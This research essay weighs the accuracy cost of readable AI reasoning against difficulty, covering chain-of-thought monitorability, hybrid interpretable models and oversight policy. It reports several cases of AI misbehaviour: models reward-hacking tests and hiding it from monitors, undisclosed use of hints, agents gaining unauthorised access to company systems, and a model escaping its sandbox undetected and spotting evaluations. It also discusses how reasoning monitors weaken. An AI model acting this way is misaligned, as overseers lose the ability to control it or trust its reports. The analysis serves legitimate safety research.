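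The tradeoff varied by subject. On competition mathematics, the model gave up more than a quarter of its token savings to recover less than a quarter of the lost monitorability. On graduate-level science, it recovered much more monitorability relative to the savings it gave up. Difficulty may explain the difference, but the model also had more relevant practice in science, because Anwar and colleagues had trained it on questions from the same source as the GPQA-Diamond test. Rewarding longer reasoning alone was also competitive with their method in this experiment, so much of the benefit may come from the extra length.

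In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a coding model that they had deliberately trained to cheat and evade its monitor. It usually wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and it kept the cheating out of its chain of thought. After they trained it with their method, the share of its programs that passed both kinds of test rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor also caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%, with few extra false alarms. The experiment seems to show a large negative tax for this model, but it doesn't show what an ordinary model would gain or lose.

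### Gibberish on hard questions

Kirchner and colleagues provide some early evidence that readability falls with difficulty. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People became worse at telling whether its solutions were correct, and their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

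The result is harder to interpret because this measure of difficulty comes from the model's own success rate. If people accept most solutions they don't have time to understand, they will be right on problems the model nearly always solves and wrong on many of the others, even if the writing is equally confusing on both.

In 2025, Jose reported that several newer models sometimes wrote chains of thought that were partly or wholly meaningless, and that this happened more often on harder questions. One was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released that January. Jose gave it 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options, and had GPT-4o score how illegible the reasoning was.

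Jose had run DeepSeek-R1 through a hosting company. Another researcher later repeated the experiment with the same code but a different company, and the gibberish disappeared.

| | Original company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Wrong answers | 40% | 29% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. The second company's version was more legible and more accurate, which suggests that the first company's version was faulty. Jose accepted this and conceded that the paper does not support some of its claims. Jose also said that the scoring had sometimes penalised reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though this seemed a smaller problem.

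The faulty version may still have produced more gibberish on harder questions. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, the second company's version gave wrong answers 48% of the time, compared with 29% over all questions, so these questions seem to have been harder than average even for a model that was working properly. Hard questions may lead to longer reasoning, which gives a small fault more time to build up, but this would apply only to faulty models. In the re-run, no response scored above 5, so there was hardly any gibberish on questions of any difficulty.

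Jose still thinks that models may benefit from illegible reasoning. The re-run doesn't rule this out, since gibberish might be better than no reasoning. But the more legible version was more accurate, which undermines the idea that illegible reasoning gives DeepSeek-R1 an advantage it would lose by writing clearly. In a separate test with 100 responses to each question, Jose had also found very little overall correlation between legibility and accuracy.

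### Hard puzzles with hints

Xiong and colleagues found a clearer decline in monitorability as problems got harder. They put hints into test questions, and a monitor had to tell from the chain of thought whether a hint had affected the answer. Across three sizes of logic puzzle, monitorability scores fell as the puzzles grew. Larger puzzles take strictly more computation to solve, so this measure of difficulty doesn't depend on which puzzles the models got wrong. Scores were also lower on graduate-level science questions than on easier, college-level ones, although those two sets differ in more than difficulty.

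Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the answer to an easy problem in writing, so its reasoning shows where the answer came from. When a problem is too hard, the model may use the hint instead without saying so.

The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Xiong and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how often the smaller model solved them in 16 attempts and trained separate copies on different sets. The table shows each copy's monitorability score on four kinds of test question.

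| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| A mixture | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Hard problems | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The copy trained on hard problems also performed much worse, so it didn't trade readability for capability. Xiong and colleagues think it rarely found a right answer and so had little to learn from. A stronger model would solve more of these problems, so the result may apply more to training on problems too hard for a particular model than to hard problems in general.

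These experiments also used small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Monitorability scores rose with the models' attention to the prompt and often fell as the answer's attention to the reasoning increased. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could therefore score well because it follows the prompt closely, even if its written reasoning has little effect on the answer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, however, the scores agreed well with a different test, which alters the end of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes to match.

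These results don't measure an interpretability tax, because Xiong and colleagues didn't require the models to be equally monitorable on every puzzle. Under that requirement, the models would have to change most on the largest puzzles, where they start out least monitorable. They might lose accuracy by giving up the hint, or they might mention that they had used it, which need not lower their accuracy.

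### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The main argument for expecting more readable reasoning on hard problems is that models need it to solve them. Most people can multiply 6 by 7 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and anyone who finds the paper can see how they did it. A language model may answer an easy question inside the network and write a justification afterwards, but on a hard enough problem it can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate steps. Emmons and colleagues test only difficult tasks because of this argument, which Emmons had developed with other colleagues in an earlier paper.

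They applied their legibility and coverage scores to five reasoning models on graduate-level science, competition mathematics, visual puzzles and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects. The models averaged between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum score for legibility, and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, which fits the re-run of Jose's experiment much better than it fits the original.

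These scores show that reasoning on hard problems can be very readable, but not that it is more readable than on easy problems, because Emmons and colleagues deliberately left easy ones out. They also scored only correct responses, because hard questions sometimes confuse a model and lower the quality of its reasoning, and they wanted to measure transparency separately from ability. But a monitor has to read incorrect responses too. Scoring only correct responses would have excluded 42 of the 60 least legible responses from Jose's faulty version of DeepSeek-R1.

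The results of Emmons and colleagues are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues, because a hint removes the need to reason. A model that can't solve a large puzzle can still copy the suggested answer without writing out any reasoning. So the argument from necessity supports monitoring for complicated plans, such as a long series of steps to get around a security system. It gives much less support to monitoring for shortcuts, such as using a leaked answer. Models may be most likely to take shortcuts on hard problems, since the honest approach is least likely to work there.

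The argument also depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A problem that one model can solve only by writing out its reasoning may be easy enough for a stronger model to solve internally, so the set of problems that require written reasoning will change as models improve.

A chain of thought can also be readable to a strong judge but of little use to a weaker reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, took more than 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models, showed progressively longer portions of them to two smaller, weaker language models, and checked whether those models could finish the problem correctly. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for how much it helped the small models. Emmons and colleagues had given the same model 99.7% for legibility, using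 the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. A capable judge can fill in a skipped step without noticing that a weaker reader couldn't follow the reasoning.

Among the 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to produce slightly less helpful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39), and controlling for length hardly changed this. One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and produced the most helpful reasoning of all.

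This comparison is between strong and weak models, not hard and easy problems. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all of the large models had answered correctly, which excluded many of the hardest. They also found that their measure helped predict how well weak monitors could check reasoning in mathematics and logic, but was less useful for questions that depend on facts. This is probably because a reader can check a clearly written deduction line by line, but has to know the chemistry already to check a claim about an obscure chemical reaction.

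## Can opaque models be confined to the hard cases?

If only some cases need a black box, a system can use a readable model for the rest. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) proposed this for cases where a black box is overkill. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, give an example that predicts reoffending in Broward County. It tries three rules in order:

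- no prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend
- more than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend
- one to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend

The rules cover 42.7% of people, and a random forest decides the other 57.3%. The combined system was correct for 68.1% of people in the test data, which was better than the forest alone.

If the residual goes to the same black box that serves as the baseline, the tax there is zero, so:

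average tax = coverage × tax on the covered cases

In the earlier invented example, the average tax was 1.7 points. Sending only the hard cases (15% of the total) to the black box would cut it to 0.5 points. The nearly hopeless cases could stay with the readable model with little loss. It is therefore best to hand over the cases with the largest tax, which may not be the hardest.

### Route, interpret, repeat

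Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, split an image classifier into several readable models, called experts, and an opaque remainder. They start with a trained black box and a second component that scores each image on named concepts, such as "grey legs". Then they follow four steps:

1. **Route.** A selector reads the concept scores and estimates the probability that the expert should handle the image. If this is at least 50%, the image goes to the expert.
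2. **Interpret.** The expert classifies the image with logical rules about its concepts. It learns mostly by imitating the black box. The selector and expert train together, and the expert has to accept a minimum share of the images (20% per round for birds).
3. **Form the residual.** Ghosh and colleagues subtract the expert's output from the black box's. They retrain the last layers of the black box to predict this difference on the images that no expert has taken.
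4. **Repeat.** The retrained network becomes the black box for the next round, with a new selector and expert. The process stops when the experts cover at least 90% of images or the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%.

Different experts can use different rules for the same species. For the bay-breasted warbler, one relied on a solid belly pattern, another on a multicoloured back and a third on grey legs.

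The table shows accuracy for birds and AUC for the medical images.

| Task | Black box, all images | Experts, covered images | Coverage | Experts plus residual network, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species (ResNet) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 |
| 200 bird species (vision transformer) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Skin lesions | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, second collection | 0.85 | 0.84 | 94% | 0.82 |
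| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 |

The experts' scores, which look close to the black box's, leave out the images the experts declined. Over all images, the combined system scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower than the black box.

Ghosh and colleagues found that both the residual network and the original black box did badly on the final residual, which held the hardest images. The tax therefore may not grow steadily with difficulty, because the floor effect described earlier leaves it less room to grow once the black box starts failing.

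For the first bird model, the table implies that the residual network was right on about two-thirds of the last tenth of images:

(0.84 − 0.90 × 0.86) / 0.10 ≈ 0.66

If the original black box did equally badly on those images, it must have been right on about 90% of the covered ones, where the experts scored 86%. All of the system's loss in accuracy would then have come from the easier images. This estimate is rough because the published scores have only two decimal places.

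It also doesn't show that the tax on the hardest images is small. Two-thirds accuracy is far better than chance with 200 species, and a readable model might reach only one-third. To find out, researchers would have to make the experts classify the images they declined.

The way the experts learn may also make the residual look harder than it is. The experts imitate the black box, and simple rules can't easily reproduce its erratic mistakes. The selector may therefore leave some images to the residual because the black box gets them wrong, even if another black box could easily get them right.

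### Accuracy against coverage

A hybrid system can usually run at several levels of coverage, the share of cases that the readable model handles. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) plots accuracy against coverage, from the black box alone at 0% to the readable model alone at 100%. The slope of this curve shows the tax on the cases that the readable model has just taken over. If the tax is concentrated and the system hands over the cases with the lowest tax first, the curve is nearly flat and then drops.

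*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) reports the figures needed to see this in one example, which predicts delinquency from a survey of children. The system is a list of rules, and for any case a user can accept the rule's answer or ask the black box instead. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Rule | Children covered | Rule correct | Black box correct | Tax (points) | Share of extra errors |
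|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 3.7 | 22% |
| Third | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 5.5 | 34% |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 19.0 | 44% |

The entire tax falls on the last 16% of children, and nearly half of it on the last 2.6%. The black box is about equally accurate on each of the last three groups, but the tax ranges from 4 to 19 points across them. A group can therefore be hard for the black box and still have a large tax.

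The sample is very small, though. The percentages fit a test set of about 805 children, in which the fourth rule would cover only 21. The rule would be right for 11 of them and the black box for 15, so a difference of four children would account for 44% of the tax.

Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people, mostly students, to choose between a rule and a black box at different levels of accuracy. About 80% would accept a rule that was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms, and at least 30% would still choose the rule when it was 25% less accurate. A single limit on the tax would therefore not suit all users.

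Larger comparisons also find that readable models can often handle many of the cases with little loss of accuracy. In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) build a list of rules by repeatedly adding the one with the fewest mistakes per case covered. They stop before the system's error on validation data exceeds the black box's by more than half a percentage point. Across 13 datasets, the rules covered 68.6% of cases and accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average.

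The rules covered between 12.4% of cases on the heart disease data and 99.9% on the COMPAS reoffending data. The COMPAS result fits the argument that simple models can suffice when outcomes are noisy, since the black box was right about only 67% of people. But low coverage doesn't always mean a large interpretability tax. On a mushroom dataset, the "black box" was itself a decision tree with perfect accuracy, and the rules still covered only 26.5% of cases.

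Frost and colleagues also show that the rules become less accurate as they cover more cases. This alone doesn't show that the interpretability tax rises, because the black box may also become less accurate on the same cases.

Ferry and colleagues let the user set a minimum coverage, the share of cases that rules must handle. On two census datasets, rules could handle about 70% of cases without reducing accuracy. On the reoffending data, accuracy peaked at intermediate coverage, so using some rules slightly improved accuracy, which amounts to a negative tax. They also trained black boxes to give extra weight to the cases the rules left over, which raised accuracy on those cases by up to 2.27 points. A hybrid can therefore benefit from a black box that specialises in the cases it will receive.

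The most recent of these methods comes close to routing by the tax itself. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, grow an ordinary tree and then decide which of its leaves should defer to the black box. In one version, a leaf defers if:

(tree's error rate in the leaf) − (black box's error rate in the leaf) > λ

The left side is the stratified tax for that leaf, and λ is the loss the user will accept to keep a case readable. If λ is 5 points, a leaf where the tree errs on 45% of cases and the black box on 43% stays with the tree. Cases in a leaf where those error rates are 12% and 4% go to the black box, although they are much easier.

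Schwartz and colleagues compared this with two methods that take the black box into account while growing the tree. Across 15 real datasets, the methods' average scores were within 0.6 points of each other. The two more elaborate methods did better on artificial data in which the black box's accuracy varied widely between regions, so they may be useful on image tasks like Ghosh and colleagues', where the black box did much worse on the residual.

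On the same collection of bird photographs, a tree with 57% coverage matched a conventional concept model. This doesn't show that the tax was zero, because that would require matching the black box. The network that detects the concepts also remains opaque.

### Can people follow the router?

A hybrid is only partly readable if people can't tell why it sent a case to one model instead of the other. Ghosh and colleagues' selector takes named concepts as input, but it is a neural network, so a person can follow an expert model's rule without knowing why the selector chose that model for the image.

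Frost and colleagues describe how this can undermine the rule as an explanation. Suppose two loan applicants both meet the condition "income below $15,000". An opaque router sends the first to the rule, which refuses the loan, and the second to the black box, which approves it. The first applicant's low income was therefore not enough to explain the refusal. Decision lists and trees avoid this problem when the same conditions determine both the routing and the answer, because everyone who follows the same path to a readable prediction then gets the same prediction.

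Many large language models use a router to send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that no single concept describes what a subnetwork handles, but combining several readable features makes the routing understandable. This explains the routing after the fact, but the subnetworks themselves stay opaque.

*PIE* avoids routing by adding a readable model's output to a black box's for every case. Everyone gets a partial explanation, but the black box's contribution to each prediction is unreadable.

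Even a readable router can fail to identify the cases that matter. It relies only on its conditions and training data, so an unusual patient who fits a common rule will get that rule's answer. The old pneumonia rule about asthma looked reliable in the data, so a router based on accuracy would have kept asthmatic patients under it. In the kidney study, the system deferred some kidneys but still lost accuracy on others that only one readable model was confident about.

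### Who checks the residual?

The cases left to the opaque model may include the people whose cases most need checking. In Ferry and colleagues' reoffending example, nobody under 24 gets a readable prediction, and neither does anyone aged 30 or over with more than three prior crimes. A judge might particularly want an explanation before detaining a 19-year-old. Frost and colleagues accept that hybrids may be unsuitable where regulators require an explanation for everyone.

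High stakes can favour either kind of model. If an error in one leaf of a tree does ten times the usual harm, a 3-point tax there counts as 30 points, which favours the black box. But explanations are also worth more when the stakes are high, which favours the readable model. The designer has to decide whether accuracy or explanation matters more in these cases.

One reply is that people can concentrate on checking the cases left to the opaque model. Ferry and colleagues suggest a committee of experts, who would have fewer cases to verify as the interpretable model's coverage rose. At 70% coverage, they would check 3,000 of every 10,000 cases.

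There is also a statistical reason to put reviewers there. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of a black box's errors but wrongly overturns 10% of its correct answers. If the black box is right on 70% of the residual, review raises accuracy by 5 points:

0.30 × 40 − 0.70 × 10 = 5

If the black box is right on 95% of easier cases, the same reviewer lowers accuracy by 7.5 points, because the reviewer has few errors to correct and many right answers to wrongly change. Reviewers can therefore be more useful on hard cases even if they are less reliable there.

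These hybrid studies don't test whether real reviewers are good enough. Ferry and colleagues only propose the committee, and the kidney study used a black box in place of the human expert. Ghosh and colleagues corrected up to 20 concept scores on the harder images, which the model's last two experts handled, and raised one bird model's accuracy from 91% to 96%. But they took the corrections from the dataset's own labels, so the gain shows what a reviewer who made no mistakes could achieve. Those images also had readable rules, which the final residual lacks.

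The indirect evidence is mixed. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, people struggled most with unclear solutions to hard problems, but they had 45 seconds, and a reviewer with fewer cases could take longer. A readable network's highlights helped ophthalmologists assess mild eye disease, but someone reviewing the hard cases left to a black box may have only its answer. A translator model could add a justification to check, but this wouldn't be the black box's actual reasoning.

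Reading the experts' rules for the covered cases can also expose faults that affect the residual. In *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Ghosh and colleagues studied a black box that recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. The experts had learned by imitating it, and one of their rules used "forest" as evidence for a landbird. After the researchers retrained the black box to ignore the background, new experts extracted from it scored between 89% and 91% on waterbirds in both settings. This worked because the fault showed up in cases that the experts covered. Their rules would not reveal a shortcut that a black box used only on the residual.

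## What would a concentrated tax mean for overseeing frontier AI?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much performance to give up for readability. If the loss falls on the cases that customers pay the most for, even a small average tax can put strong pressure on a company to drop the readability constraint.

In the invented example of 10,000 cases, the readable model was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the black box. Suppose customers pay $1 for a correct answer to a routine question, $20 for a correct answer to any other question, and nothing for a wrong answer.

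| Stratum | Revenue with black box | Revenue with readable model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | $7,680 | $7,640 | $40 |
| Hard | $24,000 | $21,600 | $2,400 |
| Nearly hopeless | $4,000 | $3,800 | $200 |
| All | $35,680 | $33,040 | $2,640 |

The readable model gives 1.9% fewer correct answers than the black box but earns 7.4% less, and 91% of the lost revenue comes from the hard cases. The loss could be much larger if a rival offers the black box at the same price, because customers with hard problems may all switch to it. The company would then lose the $21,600 it earns from them, about 65% of the readable model's revenue.

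Some customers will pay extra for a system they can check, especially if it works unsupervised for hours. But much of the harm from a failure may fall on people who didn't buy the system. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents worked for several days to gain unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no say in how closely OpenAI monitored those agents.

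This argument implies that developers face pressure, but nobody has measured how strong it is. Developers do seem to care about the cost of oversight. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, put the cost of monitoring at up to 20% of the cost of running the model in some cases, and note that developers often save money by not checking reasoning as the model produces it.

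### When is the constraint worth keeping?

A simple rule is to keep the constraint in a stratum when the harm it prevents exceeds the value it costs:

failures × rise in chance of catching each × harm per failure > extra errors × cost per error

Suppose the constraint adds 80 errors per 1,000 hard cases, as in the earlier example, and each error costs 1 unit. Two of the 1,000 cases also involve a harmful failure, such as an agent deleting records to hide a mistake. Oversight raises the chance of catching each failure in time from 30% to 90%. If an uncaught failure does 50 units of harm, the benefit is:

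2 × 0.6 × 50 = 60

That is less than the 80 units lost to the constraint, so the constraint isn't worth keeping. It becomes worth keeping when each failure does more than about 67 units of harm. At 100 units, for example, the benefit is 120.

Judging the constraint by its average effect can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose failures are equally common in every stratum and each does 50 units of harm. Over all 10,000 cases, the constraint prevents 600 units of harm and loses 170 units of value, so a company looking only at the totals would keep it everywhere. It would do better to drop the constraint on the hard cases and keep it on the rest.

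But harmful failures may well cluster in the hard cases too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that an agent can do more harm when it has more access and the stakes are higher, and people may give agents more access for difficult work. If all the failures happen on hard cases and each does 100 units of harm, the constraint is worth keeping on those cases and useless on the others. So we can't decide where to drop the constraint from the tax alone, even if it is heavily concentrated.

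A company can also have reason to drop a constraint that benefits society overall. If it bears a quarter of the harm from a 100-unit failure, the constraint brings it a benefit of 30 units at a cost of 80, so it drops the constraint despite a net benefit to society of 40 units.

The rule is hard to apply because harmful failures are rare. If researchers see two in 1,000 test cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 per 1,000. The break-even harm could then be between about 18 and 550 units.

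Some constraints also can't vary from one group of cases to another. A developer can choose to ask a model follow-up questions only in high-stakes cases, but a change to the network's structure affects every case. Treating hard cases differently would then require a second model, as in the hybrid systems that leave difficult cases to a black box.

### Harder to monitor

The benefit side of the rule depends on how well monitors work, and monitors that read chains of thought became less dependable during 2026. In March, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when they knew they were being monitored. Models with more training after pretraining had less control. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

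By November, OpenAI's researchers were more pessimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its reasoning text contains. The study links the first to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity, which means the pretrained model predicts text better. It links greater control over the text to reinforcement learning and to training on model-generated data. The researchers call both signs imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

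The UK institute reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures:

- **Unwritten reasoning.** Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems of about 6 minutes.
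- **Control over the text.** Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to do so. They still found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Unauthorised actions.** In a simulation with weak security, Claude Mythos 5.2 left its restricted environment without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

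The institute measured the 45% on a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The model succeeded undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 40-minute figure may be too high, because the institute had warned after earlier tests that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

None of these results measures how the tax changes with difficulty. The mathematics test uses a scale of difficulty, but it measures how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, not how much performance it would lose if it had to write it out.

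The simulation also gives a rough breakdown of the monitor's success by complexity. The monitor saw only the model's actions, and it caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. If watching actions is nearly enough to catch complicated misbehaviour, readable reasoning adds little, which weakens the case for accepting the tax in those cases. Readable reasoning could help more with simpler misbehaviour, but a capable model may not need to write anything down to carry it out.

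We can tentatively infer from OpenAI's study that if better pretraining makes models harder to monitor, a developer that wants to preserve monitorability may have to give up some general improvement. This tax would fall mainly on harder problems, because current models already solve most easy ones. But this assumes that nothing else can restore monitorability, and some training methods look promising. Anwar and colleagues found that their method also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose chains of thought they had not deliberately degraded.

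### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

An ordinary language model passes each token once through a fixed stack of layers before choosing the next token. With recurrent depth, the model runs some of those layers several times. It can therefore do more computation before each token it writes, and may need to write fewer intermediate steps. A larger ordinary model can also do more computation without writing.

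Kahn (2026), an editor at *Fortune*, reported in September that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of Astra to make the model more efficient. Safety experts worried that people would lose the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning sooner as a result. If recurrent depth saves money, a company could profit from using more of it, and its rivals would have a reason to follow.

According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI disputed that the method had made Astra's thinking less transparent. It said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but not by design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitoring was getting harder for reasons other than changes in architecture. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki still accepts that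 developers can rely less and less on reading chains of thought.

If recurrent depth explains much of the decline, developers could avoid using it and accept the lost efficiency. If the decline comes mostly from general capability, as OpenAI thinks, avoiding recurrent depth would prevent much less of it. OpenAI's November study is compatible with either explanation, since it found that both pretraining and architecture affect how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

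A fair test would be to train two otherwise similar models with the same amount of compute, one with recurrent depth and one without, and compare their accuracy and monitorability at each level of difficulty. I expect the extra passes to help most on problems that need many sequential steps, which would concentrate the tax on hard problems.

### Publishing where the tax falls

Applying the decision rule requires figures for each stratum, and only developers could produce most of them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report that draws on 25 expert interviews, recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asks every frontier laboratory to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' perplexity relates to the difficulty of the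 problems they can solve without written reasoning.

Those figures would show whether monitoring is getting harder, but not how large a tax it would take to stop the decline. To show that, a developer would have to report the tax for each stratum, along with how much the constraint helps monitors catch failures there.

One objection is that the comparison may require training a second frontier model, which is expensive. Developers could compare smaller models instead, but a small model fails on many problems that a frontier model can solve, so its tax may peak at a different difficulty. Publishing the results could also backfire. Every competitor can see from a table showing an 8-point loss on hard cases where it would gain most by dropping the constraint, and detailed catch rates reveal where monitors are weak.

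Giving the figures to independent assessors would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot of this kind, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Assessors would still have to deal with models that can often tell when they are being tested. In one of the UK institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, so it may behave differently in use.

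### Commitments to stay monitorable

If the main problem is competition, developers could agree on a minimum level of monitorability. If they all kept to it, none would lose customers with hard problems to a rival whose models fell below it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, took a step in this direction by recommending that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI has since said that it will not let monitoring degrade beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not given a number for that limit.

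A concentrated tax makes such an agreement valuable but fragile. When more of the tax falls on well-paid work, a company gains more by breaking the agreement while others keep it. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach because, as the dispute over Astra shows, they can learn little about a model's architecture.

If monitorability falls as models improve, a fixed minimum might also eventually require a company to withhold a better model. Supporters may see that as the purpose of the commitment, because a more capable model can do more damage when nobody can monitor it. But companies would then be under the most pressure to abandon the commitment.

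In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AISI says it hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but doesn't want to impose requirements on developers. Pachocki favours mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

### Architectures that are easier to monitor

Developers could instead build models whose activity is partly visible even when the models don't write it down. Watts and Sokol propose dividing a model into general and specialist modules, and confining dangerous subjects such as virology to the specialists. A router sends each token to the relevant modules, and a monitor watches the routing. Use of the virology module would be a reason for closer scrutiny, especially if the model also used components for deception and long-term planning. The developer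 could then switch off the module or require a person's approval.

A model can't easily hide its use of a capability that exists in only one module. Reading the routing should also take much less compute than having another language model read every chain of thought. Because only the dangerous capabilities need their own modules, there might be almost no tax on a difficult proof or a hard scheduling problem. The tax would fall more on people with legitimate work in the restricted subjects, such as vaccine researchers.

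Watts and Sokol expect the loss of capability to be tolerable, but the design is a proposal, and they acknowledge that related methods have had little testing at frontier scale. Knowledge may leak between modules during training, which would make the routing falsely reassuring. Even with perfect separation, the routing would show which capabilities a model was using but not why, since a vaccine researcher's request and a dangerous one could use the same virology module. Developers may also have to build the separation in from the start, so it would do little for models already in use.

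### Legal duties for high-risk uses

A law can bind every competitor at once, including those that would break a voluntary agreement. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI systems must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them, because without that scrutiny nobody can hold anyone properly accountable for what the systems do. Readable reasoning can also help investigators work out what happened after a failure, even if no monitor caught it in time, and the simple decision rule leaves out this benefit. METR's investigators relied heavily on chains of thought when they examined the Hugging Face incident.

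The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases its strictest transparency duties on what a system is used for. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing credit and, in some cases, predicting reoffending. A company that supplies a system for one of these uses must make it transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output, and must design it so that people can oversee it. People affected by certain decisions made using such a system can also ask for an explanation of its role.

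The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They include technical documentation for most models and risk assessment for the most capable ones.

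Classifying systems by use picks out high-stakes cases better than difficult ones. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use even when an application is easy to judge, but a hard software task may fall outside the category even though an agent working on it could do serious damage. The Act also doesn't require an inherently interpretable model. A supplier might comply by documenting a black box well and explaining its outputs after the fact, which would avoid most of the tax but leave people unable to follow how the model reached them.

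A stricter law that required readable models for every high-risk use would remove that option, but it could do harm where the tax falls on valuable cases, as it seemed to in the kidney study. The law could make an exception where a supplier showed that the gain from using a black box in a particular stratum exceeded the expected harm. The regulator would then need reliable estimates of rare failures, and the supplier would have an incentive to make those failures look rarer than they are.
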